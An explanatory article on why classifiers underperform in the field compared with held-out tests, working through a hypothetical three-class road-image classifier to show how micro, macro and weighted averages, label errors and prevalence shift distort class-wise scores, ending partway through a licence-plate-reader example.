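# Why classifiers do worse in the field than on held-out tests, and how to report class-wise results honestly

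## What does a classification report measure, and what does it assume?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A spam filter has two classes, while a model that reads images from a car's front camera might have dozens. Nearly all modern classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Before putting a classifier to use, developers run it once on a held-out test set, made up of labelled examples that had no part in the learning or tuning, and count how often it is right for each class. The result is usually a small table of scores, which many engineers call a "classification report" after the function of that name in scikit-learn, a free Python library for machine learning.

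Readers tend to take the table as a forecast of field performance, meaning how often the classifier is right in actual use. Whether the forecast is good depends on facts about the test data that the table doesn't show.

### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A trained classifier computes a score for every class, ideally a probability, and a separate rule then turns the scores into a decision. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares the two steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The common rule is to pick the highest score when there are many classes and to apply a threshold when there are two. By default, scikit-learn's binary classifiers predict the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5.

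The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so it need not be 0.5. A doctor screening for tumours would much rather order some unnecessary follow-up tests than miss a cancer, and so wants a lower threshold. In an insurance example from the same guide, the threshold that minimised the company's costs was about 0.02.

A classifier's operating point is its threshold together with the error rates at that threshold. With a lower threshold for "pedestrian", the classifier finds more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms. A classification report covers only one operating point. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) added a function that computes a metric at every possible threshold, so publishing results for the other thresholds now takes very little work.

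### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose the architecture, training time and threshold, and keep the test data for a single final measurement.

A model that merely repeated the labels it had already seen would get a perfect score on its training data but would, as scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* puts it, "fail to predict anything useful" on new data. A third part is needed because developers use validation scores to choose a model. Suppose a team tries fifty variants that all truly find 60% of pedestrians but make somewhat different mistakes. On any particular hundred pedestrians, the luckiest variant will probably score well above 60%, and the team will keep it. Its validation score is therefore too high, and only fresh data can correct it.

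Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count any data that developers monitor to decide when to stop training as development data, whatever it is called. They also point to a common gap in testing. After choosing the settings, a team may refit the model on the combined training and validation data, and the refitted model can be tested independently only if an untouched test set still exists.

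### The confusion matrix

A hypothetical classifier sorts road images into three classes: clear road, vehicle and pedestrian. Its developers test it on 10,000 images, each with one true class. The confusion matrix shows how many images from each true class the classifier assigned to each of the three classes.

| True class | Called clear | Called vehicle | Called pedestrian | Support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
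| Clear road | 8,910 | 80 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Vehicle | 45 | 850 | 5 | 900 |
| Pedestrian | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| All images | 8,985 | 940 | 75 | 10,000 |

Support is the number of true cases of a class in the test set. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, from 8,910 down to 60. The rows here are the true classes, following the convention in scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, but *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts predictions in the rows. Mistaking one layout for the other swaps precision and recall, so it helps to check which one a matrix uses before reading it.

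Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of a class's true cases that the classifier finds. The classifier found 60 of the 100 pedestrian images, so pedestrian recall is 60%. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct. The classifier labeled 75 images "pedestrian" and 60 of those labels were correct, so pedestrian precision is 80%. Recall is calculated along a row of the confusion matrix and precision down a column, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that labeled every image "pedestrian" would have 100% recall for the class and 1% precision.

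F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For pedestrians, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 = 0.686, while the ordinary mean would be 0.70. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall, and the difference between the two means grows as precision and recall move apart. Opitz gives an equivalent formula in counts, twice the correct predictions divided by the sum of predicted and true cases, which here is 120 / (75 + 100).

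| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear road | 8,910 / 8,985 = 99.2% | 8,910 / 9,000 = 99.0% | 0.991 |
| Vehicle | 850 / 940 = 90.4% | 850 / 900 = 94.4% | 0.924 |
| Pedestrian | 60 / 75 = 80.0% | 60 / 100 = 60.0% | 0.686 |

Each step from the matrix to a single number loses information. A different classifier that found 72 of the 100 pedestrians, and called 110 images "pedestrian" in total, would also have an F1 of 0.686. It would miss 28 people where the first misses 40, but raise 38 false alarms instead of 15. Which classifier is better for a car depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and F1 doesn't measure that. Recall also leaves out what the classifier called the pedestrians it missed, which only the matrix shows. Of the 40 that the first classifier missed, it called 10 "vehicle" and 30 "clear road". A car might well brake for the 10, but it would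 have no reason to brake for the 30.

### What scikit-learn prints

For these 10,000 images the function prints the following:

```
              precision    recall  f1-score   support

  clear road       0.99      0.99      0.99      9000
     vehicle       0.90      0.94      0.92       900
  pedestrian       0.80      0.60      0.69       100

    accuracy                           0.98     10000
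   macro avg       0.90      0.84      0.87     10000
weighted avg       0.98      0.98      0.98     10000
```

The top rows show the class scores from above, which scikit-learn rounds to two decimal places by default. Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier got right, 9,820 of 10,000. The last two rows average the class scores, first with equal weight for each class and then weighted by support.

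The function's output can mislead in a few ways. If the classifier never predicts a class, that class's precision is zero divided by zero. According to scikit-learn's *classification_report*, the function prints 0.00 and issues a warning by default. It does the same for the recall of a class with no test cases. Only the support column shows whether a recall of 0.00 means that the classifier failed on the class, as with a support of 500, or that the class was never tested, as with a support of 0. When a user asks for only some of the classes, a "micro avg" row can replace accuracy. That row pools the decisions for the chosen classes and may differ considerably from accuracy over all classes.

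Neither the threshold nor the origin of the images is in the printout.

### What a held-out score estimates

The classifier found 60 of these 100 pedestrians, but using that result to predict how it will do on the next one requires an assumption. If the test images are independent draws from some source, the share the classifier gets right (its held-out score) estimates its chance of being right on another independent draw from the same source. This estimate has a margin of error, which is not small for a class with 100 cases.

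Baygin and colleagues write the target as an expected loss:

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here X is an input, Y its true class and f(X) the classifier's prediction. L is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over all the cases the classifier will receive in use. With that simple loss, R(f) is the probability of an error. We estimate R(f) by the average loss over the sampled cases in the test set, which in the road example is 180 errors in 10,000 images, or 1.8%. The class scores are also estimates. In Opitz's account, recall approximates the probability that the classifier predicts "pedestrian" given that the image shows one, and precision approximates the probability that the image shows one given that the classifier predicted it.

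"Independent draws from one source" combines two requirements, which statisticians abbreviate to i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Every case must come from the same process, and no case may depend on the ones drawn before it. According to the cross-validation guide for scikit-learn, the software that prints the scores, this assumption "rarely holds in practice".

A camera that films one person crossing the street yields dozens of nearly identical frames, and a classifier that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so the frames are not independent cases. Baygin and colleagues give a rough correction for groups of similar size: divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. In their example, 600 short segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, have a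 correlation of 0.6 and count as about 48 independent cases. If the 100 pedestrian images were 20 frames of each of five people, with the same correlation, they would count as about eight.

### When the estimate and the field come apart

Even with independent draws, the held-out score measures field performance only if developers left the test set untouched, cases in the field come from the same distribution, and the labels are correct. If any of these conditions fails, the score may still be an accurate measurement, but not of how the classifier will do in use.

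A test score can become biased even if no test image enters the training data. If a developer checks the test score, adjusts the pedestrian threshold, checks again and keeps the better result, they have used the test set as a validation set, and the score they keep is likewise partly due to luck. The published table doesn't show whether this happened, so readers have to rely on the developers' account of how often they checked the test score.

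Checking the 10,000 test images, however carefully, cannot establish that they have the same distribution as images from the field. Suppose that 80 of the 100 test pedestrians appeared in daylight, where the classifier found 52, and 20 at night, where it found 8. Recall is 65% by day, 40% by night and 60% overall. In a place where half of the pedestrians appear after dark, overall recall would be 52.5%, even if recall by day and by night stayed the same. The problem is worse for conditions missing from the test set, such as snow or a different camera, about which the test may provide no information at all.

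Even widely used test sets don't fully meet the condition that labels are correct. A 2021 estimate, recounted in *BigO(Bench)* (2025), put label errors at 3.3% or more on average across ten of them. KITTI, a road-scene dataset from 2012, is closer to the running example. When Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers relabel its pedestrians for *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), they found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurately placed.

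Label errors can make a reported score too high or too low. If 20 of the images labeled "clear road" actually contain a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked, and the classifier called all 20 clear, then there are 120 pedestrian images and recall is 50%, not the reported 60%. If instead the 10 clear-road images that the classifier called "pedestrian" do contain one, then 10 false alarms become correct detections, precision rises from 80% to 93%, and recall rises to 70 of 110, or 64%.

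Correcting the labels in a real test set can lower or raise a model's score. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled all seven of KITTI's object classes and rescored several detectors, which are models that locate objects as well as classify them. They used average precision, which summarises precision and recall across thresholds on a scale of 0 to 100. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that accepts any object name as a query, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many of the detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects without labels.

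These swings should be discounted somewhat, because the new labels cover areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care", and most of the added objects are small. Missing labels came to 57% of the original number when every object that annotators thought more likely than not to be real was included, but only 2.4% when the count was limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed. Whether KITTI's labels are badly wrong therefore depends a good deal on whether the system has to detect objects such as distant, half-hidden pedestrians.

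Label errors are especially common in test sets that researchers build from difficult images. An image gets into such a set because models' predictions differ from its label, which can happen because the label is wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated label-error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, than in ImageNet itself. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting the labels on a 598-image sample of one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points.

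The order of the models changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the results before and after correction (1 means an identical order). Penquitt and colleagues (2026) also describe rankings as largely stable, and on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, only models ranked close together swap places. On KITTI, though, their results show RT-DETR far ahead of Grounding DINO under the old labels and well behind it under the new ones. A flawed test set may still be good enough for choosing between two similar models. It is much weaker support for a claim that a detector finds 60% of pedestrians, because that number changes directly with the labels.

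## How do micro, macro and weighted averages hide a failing class?

The road classifier misses 40 of its 100 test pedestrians and still has an accuracy of 98.2%. Pedestrians make up only 1% of the test images, so missing them all would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. Other averages give pedestrians more weight, by an amount that depends on the formula and sometimes on the mix of classes in the test set.

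### The formulas

Suppose a test set has N cases in K classes, and n_c of those cases belong to class c. This count is the class's support. A true positive (TP) for a class is a case of that class that the classifier labels correctly. A false positive (FP) is a case of another class that the classifier assigns to this one, and a false negative (FN) is a case of this class that it assigns to another.

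A macro average is the plain mean of the class scores. For recall, writing R₁ for the recall of class 1 and so on:

Macro recall = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

A weighted average multiplies each class score by the class's support:

Weighted recall = (n₁R₁ + n₂R₂ + … + n_K R_K) / N

Macro and weighted precision and F1 work the same way, with the class precisions or F1s in place of the recalls. A micro average skips the class scores and adds up the counts for all classes first, which Σ stands for here:

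Micro precision = ΣTP / (ΣTP + ΣFP)

Micro recall = ΣTP / (ΣTP + ΣFN)

Micro F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

For the road classifier, macro F1 is (0.991 + 0.924 + 0.686) / 3 = 0.867 and macro recall is (0.990 + 0.944 + 0.600) / 3 = 0.845. Weighted F1 is 0.90 × 0.991 + 0.09 × 0.924 + 0.01 × 0.686 = 0.982. The pedestrian score has a weight of one third in each macro average and one hundredth in weighted F1.

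### Why the micro averages equal accuracy

When every image has one true class and the classifier assigns it exactly one, each mistake produces one false negative and one false positive. For example, a pedestrian labelled "clear road" is a false negative for "pedestrian" and a false positive for "clear road". Across all classes, the total false positives and total false negatives therefore both equal the number of errors. This makes micro precision and micro recall both equal to accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by N, and micro F1, their harmonic mean, is equal to it too. For the road images, the false positives are 75 + 90 + 15 = 180, the false negatives are 90 + 50 + 40 = 180, and all three micro scores are 9,820 / 10,000.

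Weighted recall also equals accuracy. The recall of class c is TP_c / n_c, so multiplying it by n_c gives TP_c. Summing TP_c over the classes and dividing by the number of test examples gives accuracy. Accuracy, micro F1 and weighted recall are therefore the same number, and a paper that lists all three has reported only one result.

Weighted precision and weighted F1 don't simplify like this, though they are often close to weighted recall. Here they are 0.98187 and 0.98175. Weighted F1 is slightly lower than both weighted precision and weighted recall, which could not happen if it were their harmonic mean. The documentation for scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support* warns that this can happen.

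Micro averages no longer equal accuracy when someone leaves out a class, so scikit-learn then prints "micro avg" instead of "accuracy". It does the same when a case can have several labels. If the road report left out "clear road", the classifier would have 910 correct detections among 1,015 predictions and 1,000 true cases, for a micro precision of 0.897, a micro recall of 0.910 and a micro F1 of 0.903. These figures are arguably a fairer summary than the accuracy of 0.982, because they exclude the 8,910 correctly recognised empty roads.

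An older release of the library, 0.20, printed a "micro avg" row even when the report included every class, as shown by an example in the mailing-list thread *Micro average in classification report*. If the three numbers in that row are identical, they are probably just accuracy.

Some authors also confuse the names of the micro and weighted averages. *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) gives the formula for weighted F1 under the heading "Weighted (Micro) Average F1-score". The two scores happen to agree to three decimals on the road images, but they can differ noticeably. In *Why only Micro-F1?*, Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested models that identify how two things named in a sentence are related. With the large "no relation" class left out, as is usual in that field, one model had a micro F1 of 71.5 and a weighted F1 of 67.8 out of 100.

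### A classifier that finds no pedestrians

Now suppose the road classifier starts mislabeling the 60 pedestrian images it used to get right, calling them all "clear road", and nothing else changes. Of the 100 pedestrian images, it now calls 90 "clear road" and 10 "vehicle".

| Score | Original classifier | No pedestrians found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy and all micro averages | 0.982 | 0.976 |
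| Weighted F1 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Macro F1 | 0.867 | 0.637 |
| Macro recall | 0.845 | 0.645 |
| Pedestrian recall | 0.600 | 0.000 |

At scikit-learn's default of two decimals, the accuracy row reads 0.98 for both classifiers.

Accuracy falls by the pedestrians' share of the test set times the loss in their recall, or 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. Macro recall falls by 0.20, because it gives each of the three classes a weight of one third, however many images the class has. High accuracy is also easier to reach on an imbalanced test set. A program that labelled every image "clear road" would have an accuracy of 0.90 and a weighted F1 of 0.85, but a macro recall of only 0.33.

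The macro averages drop sharply here, but readers can't tell from a macro F1 of 0.637 which class failed, or whether any class failed completely. Three classes with an F1 of 0.637 each would give the same figure.

Macro precision can also hide a class that the classifier never predicts. The broken classifier still labels 15 images "pedestrian", all wrongly, so its pedestrian precision is 0 / 15. If it labelled those 15 correctly, it would never predict "pedestrian", and the precision would be undefined. By default, scikit-learn counts the undefined value as 0, which gives a macro precision of 0.63. A user can instead have it count the value as 1 or leave the class out of the average. Macro precision then becomes 0.96 or 0.94 respectively, even though the classifier has stopped detecting pedestrians. Recall and F1 avoid this problem as long as the test set contains pedestrians, because the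 missed pedestrians keep the denominators above zero.

The default can also make a macro average too low. One example in scikit-learn's documentation requests results for three classes, but only one occurs in the test data. Recall for that class is 0.67, but macro recall is 0.22 because the two absent classes count as zeros.

### Opitz's five properties

Opitz compares metrics by asking whether they have five properties:

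- **Monotonicity:** an extra correct case never lowers the score, and an extra error never raises it.
- **Class sensitivity:** the score depends on which classes the errors involve as well as on how many there are.
- **Decomposability:** the score is an unweighted mean of separate class scores.
- **Prevalence invariance:** the score stays the same when the share of each class changes but the classifier recognises each class as well as before.
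- **Chance correction:** guessing without looking at the input has a known ceiling, which doesn't depend on the class mix.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro F1 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Macro recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Macro precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Macro F1 (mean of class F1s) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
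| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Matthews correlation | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Macro recall is the only one of these metrics with all five properties, including prevalence invariance. If the clear-road images are cut from 9,000 to 900 and the classifier's error rates for each class stay the same, macro recall remains 0.845, because each class's recall uses only that class's images. Accuracy falls from 0.982 to 0.948 because the easy class has less weight. Macro F1 rises from 0.867 to 0.880 because fewer clear roads produce fewer false alarms, and precision depends on prevalence. If every class had the same number of images, accuracy would also be 0.845, so Opitz treats macro recall as accuracy recalculated for classes of equal size.

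Weighted F1 can rise when the test set gains a case that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a test set has 10 vehicles and 30 clear roads, and a classifier calls all 40 "vehicle". The F1 is 0.40 for vehicles and zero for clear roads, so weighted F1 is 0.100. If the test set gains one more vehicle, which the classifier calls "clear road", accuracy drops from 25.0% to 24.4%. But weighted F1 rises to 0.105, because vehicles, the class with the higher F1, now have more weight.

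An added error can raise weighted F1 because it changes the class supports. On a fixed set of images, correcting a prediction always raises the score. Algebra shows that an added error can raise weighted F1 only while it is below 0.5, and most classifiers that anyone would deploy score higher than that. The defect therefore matters mainly when comparing weak models across different test sets.

None of the five properties guarantees that a metric will fall far when one class fails. Macro recall has all five and can still be high then, particularly when there are many classes.

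### Two scores called "macro F1"

The macro F1 used so far is the mean of the class F1s, which is also what scikit-learn computes. Other authors average precision and recall over the classes first, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) call the first version "averaged F1" and the second "F1 of averages". For the road classifier, averaged F1 is 0.867 and F1 of averages is 0.871, a difference too small to matter.

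They can be much further apart. In an example adapted from the same paper, a two-class model labels all 100 vehicle images "vehicle", but it also gives that label to 10,000 of 10,100 clear-road images.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicle | 0.0099 | 1.0000 | 0.0196 |
| Clear road | 1.0000 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Mean | 0.5050 | 0.5050 | 0.0196 |

Averaged F1 is 0.02, which seems about right for a model that is wrong on 98% of the images. F1 of averages is 0.505 because it combines the high recall for vehicles with the high precision for clear roads, although neither class has both.

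Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. The gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of classes, K, is even, and to 0.5 − 1/(2K²) when K is odd, which is 0.444 for three classes. It grows when a classifier predicts some labels too often and others too rarely, which is common on imbalanced data. In a simulation of 1,000 datasets with classes split 95% to 5%, random guessing scored about 0.56 on F1 of averages and about 0.41 on averaged F1.

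The choice of formula can change which model scores higher. In one of their examples, making a classifier favour one class raises F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend using averaged F1, or at least stating which formula was used. The confusion has hurt one team at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests. Opitz quotes a 2023 report in which the team explains that it developed its model without knowing that the organisers computed macro F1 from averaged precision and recall.

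### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Balanced accuracy also has more than one definition. In scikit-learn, it means macro recall, which is 0.845 for the road classifier. The scikit-learn user guide says there is no firm consensus for more than two classes and lists two other definitions. One takes the lower of precision and recall for each class and averages these values over the classes, which gives 0.831. The other averages each class's recall with its specificity, the share of cases from other classes that the classifier does not assign to that class, and then averages the results over the classes, which gives 0.908.

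The version of balanced accuracy that uses specificity is a poor choice for rare classes. Almost any classifier has high specificity on a rare class because it seldom predicts that class. The classifier that finds no pedestrians therefore has a pedestrian specificity of 0.998 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on this definition, compared with 0.645 using macro recall.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the number of correct predictions with the number to expect by chance. With p_c for the number of times the classifier predicts class c, the formula is:

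MCC = (N × ΣTP − Σn_c p_c) / √[(N² − Σp_c²) × (N² − Σn_c²)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for random guessing. A classifier that assigned the road labels at random, in the same proportions as the real one, would get about 8,172 images right. The real one gets 9,820 right, and its MCC is 0.902.

*Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) describes MCC as remaining informative when class frequencies are unequal. MCC does correct for a dominant class, so the program that always answers "clear road" would score zero. But when the road classifier stops finding pedestrians, MCC falls only from 0.902 to 0.865, because most of the score comes from telling vehicles from clear roads, which the classifier still does well. Cohen's kappa, a related chance-corrected score, falls by almost exactly the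 same amount. Opitz also finds that MCC is harder to interpret than kappa and gives higher scores to classifiers that favour some labels over others.

### Choosing an average

Researchers seldom explain their choice of metric. Opitz examined 42 papers by organisers of SemEval classification contests from the previous five years. Only about a quarter gave a formula for the metric, and roughly one in nine gave an argument for it that Opitz considered sensible. Nearly three quarters gave either no argument or a stock phrase such as "As is standard". The sample covers one contest series in one field, though Opitz took a quick look elsewhere and reports the same vagueness.

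Accuracy is the right summary when every error is equally serious and the test set has the same mix of classes as the field. It then estimates the share of future cases that the classifier will get right, which is easy to understand. A company sorting its own archive of documents might meet both conditions, but a carmaker doesn't, because failing to brake for a person is far more serious than braking for nothing.

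Weighted F1 reflects the class distribution, which is the usual argument for using it and the one *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* makes. But accuracy also reflects the distribution and is easier to interpret. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), which tests language models on sorting software requirements, rejects weighted F1 as the headline score because the majority class can dominate it, and reports macro F1 instead.

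Macro recall suits a classifier whose users don't know how common each class will be. Macro F1 is better when false alarms also matter, but it depends partly on how common each class is in the test set. Both give every class equal weight, though the scikit-learn documentation notes that classes are often not equally important.

Macro recall gives each class equal weight. The road classifier's data has 90 times as many clear-road images as pedestrian images, so one missed pedestrian lowers macro recall as much as 90 misclassified clear roads. That ratio may be sensible for a car or far too low, but nobody chose it, and it would drop to 9 to 1 if the developers collected 1,000 pedestrian images instead of 100. A team that can estimate, even roughly, how serious each kind of error is would do better to multiply those estimates by the counts in the confusion matrix.

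The choice of average matters much more for some models than for others. Harbecke and colleagues compared two models on TACRED, a dataset with 42 relation types. The models nearly tied on micro F1, at 71.5 and 72.5, but their macro F1s were 43.1 and 60.3, so one was far worse on the rare relations. Papers that use TACRED customarily report only micro F1, which would not reveal this difference.

On another dataset, one model led by 0.7 points on micro F1, but the other led by 5.1 points on macro F1. The macro result is somewhat suspect because one of the 18 classes had a single test sentence. Getting that sentence right or wrong could move macro F1 by as much as 5.6 points, more than the gap between the models. With intermediate weights, such as support raised to the power of three quarters, the model with the higher micro F1 stayed ahead.

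Intermediate weights make macro averages less noisy but do little to reveal a failure on pedestrians. On the road images, the three-quarters rule would give pedestrians a weight of 2.8%, so the score would fall only from 0.972 to 0.950 if the classifier stopped finding them.

Macro averages can also hide a bad class even without noise. A model with a recall of 0.95 on 19 classes and zero on a twentieth, pedestrians, would have a macro recall of 0.90. A milder case occurred in a 2017 SemEval contest on classifying tweets by sentiment, which ranked entries by macro recall. In Opitz's reanalysis, the joint winners each found only about 51% of the tweets in one of the three classes. A lower-ranked system found at least 64% of the tweets in every class and had the highest accuracy among the top eight.

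Some averages penalise a failing class more heavily. The geometric mean of the class recalls, which Opitz includes as a variant, is zero whenever any class has zero recall. For the road classifier, it falls from 0.82 to zero after the failure. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), on predicting injury severity in automated-driving crashes, adds "minority recall", the mean recall over the rare classes. The result depends on which classes count as rare. If only pedestrians do, the original road classifier's minority recall is 0.60. If vehicles do too, it is 0.77, and would still be 0.47 if the classifier found no pedestrians.

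## What happens to precision when a class is rarer in the field?

Pedestrians appear in 1 of every 100 test images for the road classifier. They may well be rarer in the field, since developers often collect extra images of a rare class to have enough for testing. Suppose only 1 field image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, clear roads and vehicles keep their ten-to-one ratio, and the classifier handles each class as it did in the test. It still finds 60% of pedestrians, but only about 28% of its pedestrian alerts are correct, down from 80%.

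Precision falls because the classifier raises fewer correct alerts but about the same number of false ones. In 100,000 field images there are 100 pedestrians, and the classifier finds 60. In the test it called 15 of the 9,900 other images "pedestrian", or one in 660, so it will raise about 151 false alerts on the other 99,900 field images. If pedestrians were still 1 in 100, it would raise 600 correct alerts and 150 false ones.

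### Precision from Bayes' rule

Precision depends on recall (R), prevalence (π) and the false-positive rate (F). Prevalence is the share of all cases that belong to the class. The false-positive rate is the share of cases outside the class that the classifier wrongly assigns to it, which equals one minus specificity.

The share of all images that show a pedestrian and get the label "pedestrian" is πR. The share that show no pedestrian but get the label anyway is (1 − π)F. Precision is the first divided by the sum of the two:

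Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alert given a pedestrian into the chance of a pedestrian given an alert. For the test set, πR is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0060 and (1 − π)F is 0.99 × 0.001515 = 0.0015, so precision is 0.80. At a prevalence of 0.001, the two terms are 0.0006 and 0.0015, so precision falls to 0.28.

The rule is simpler in odds, the ratio of correct alerts to false ones:

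Correct : false = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The road classifier's R / F is 396 at any prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 100, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so there are 396 / 99 = 4 correct alerts for each false one. Each tenfold fall in prevalence divides that ratio by roughly ten.

| Pedestrian prevalence | Correct alerts per 100,000 images | False alerts per 100,000 images | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
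| 1 in 10 | 6,000 | 136 | 97.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 150 | 80.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 151 | 28.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 152 | 3.8% |

Better recall would do little to fix this. If the classifier found every pedestrian at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, with the same false-positive rate, its precision would be only 40%. To get back to 80% precision with the old recall, it would have to cut false alerts from one in 660 images to about one in 6,660.

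Whether 28% precision is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. A driver might tolerate a dashboard light that is wrong most of the time, but is unlikely to tolerate emergency braking that is wrong as often.

### Restating a report for a known prevalence

Label shift is a distribution shift in which class prevalence, p(y), changes but the distribution of images within each class, p(x | y), stays fixed, where y is the true class and x is the image. The classifier's decision depends only on the image, so the chance that it calls a vehicle "pedestrian" is the same in the field as in the test. The proportions within each row of the confusion matrix therefore stay the same, and only the row totals change.

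We can restate a report for field conditions by dividing each row of the confusion matrix by its support, then multiplying it by the number of cases of that class expected in the field. For 100,000 field images with 100 pedestrians, the clear-road and vehicle rows are both multiplied by 10.09, and the pedestrian row stays the same.

| True class | Called clear | Called vehicle | Called pedestrian | Expected cases |
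|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear road | 89,910 | 807 | 101 | 90,818 |
| Vehicle | 454 | 8,577 | 50 | 9,082 |
| Pedestrian | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| All images | 90,394 | 9,395 | 211 | 100,000 |

Some totals are off by one because of rounding. Recomputing the scores from the new matrix lowers pedestrian F1 from 0.69 to 0.39 and macro F1 from 0.867 to 0.769, while macro recall stays at 0.845. Accuracy rises from 98.2% to 98.5% because the cases the classifier is worst at are now rarer.

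The same method shows how misleading scores from artificially balanced test sets can be. With equal numbers of clear roads, vehicles and pedestrians, this classifier would have a pedestrian precision of 98.9%.

Anyone who reads the classifier's scores as probabilities also has to correct them for the change in prevalence. Suppose the scores are accurate at the test prevalence, and an image gets a pedestrian probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If the prevalence falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the odds are multiplied by 99 / 999, and the probability drops to 9%. A developer who wants alerts only above 50% in the field would need a threshold of about 91% on the original scores. That would raise precision and lower recall, but the printed matrix covers only the old threshold, so readers can't calculate the size of either change from it.

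### When reweighting fails

Bayes' rule always holds. What can fail is the assumption that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the field.

A change of place often alters both the number of pedestrians and how they look. Motorways have few pedestrians, and some are standing beside broken-down cars at night. The classifier finds a smaller share of pedestrians at night than by day, so if half the pedestrians in the field appear after dark, recall is 52.5% and precision falls a little further, to 26%.

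Changes in the images without people matter more. If the new roads have more signs and bollards that the classifier mistakes for people, and the false-positive rate doubles, precision drops to 17%. Reweighting would not reveal this drop, because it uses the false-positive rate from the held-out test.

Adjusting only the pedestrian prevalence is also a mistake when the mix of other classes has changed. The classifier labels 1 in 180 vehicle images "pedestrian", but only 1 in 900 clear-road images. On a busy street with 1 pedestrian image in 1,000 and the rest split evenly between vehicles and clear roads, it would raise 333 false alerts per 100,000 images, for a precision of 15%. The full matrix still gives the correct precision because this is pure label shift, but the two-class formula with the old value of F does not.

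Some field cases may not belong to any row of the confusion matrix. If the matrix has no class for cyclists, for example, we can't use it to predict how the classifier will label them.

The restated precision is also noisy, because the estimate of 151 false alerts comes from just 15 test images. If chance had produced 10 such images, the restated precision would be 37%, and with 20 it would be 23%. A classifier with no false pedestrian alerts in the test would have a restated precision of 100% at any prevalence, which is not credible.

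Counting alerts is a partial check that needs no labels. The new matrix predicts 211 pedestrian alerts per 100,000 images. If the deployed classifier raises 600, something in the calculation is wrong. It could be the prevalence, which often has to be estimated, or the error rates.

### Licence plate readers in Roseville

Automated licence plate readers photograph passing vehicles. Software reads the plates, compares them with a "hotlist" of plates that police are looking for, and sends an alert when it finds a match. The system is in effect a classifier for a very rare class, wanted vehicles.

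The Roseville Police Department in California checked 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024. It found that 416 (29%) were correct matches and 1,011 (71%) were misreads, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). Flock Safety, which makes the cameras, told Business Insider that they read more than 96% of plate characters accurately in optimal conditions.

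The 96% and the 71% are compatible, because one counts characters and the other counts alerts. Between them is a third unit, the plate.

A standard California car plate has seven characters. If each has a 96% chance of being read correctly, and errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 0.96⁷, or about 75%. But errors are probably not independent, since dirt or blur can spoil several characters at once. With 96% of characters correct, the share of fully correct plates could be anything from 72%, if every error fell on a different plate, to 96%, if every misread plate had all seven characters wrong.

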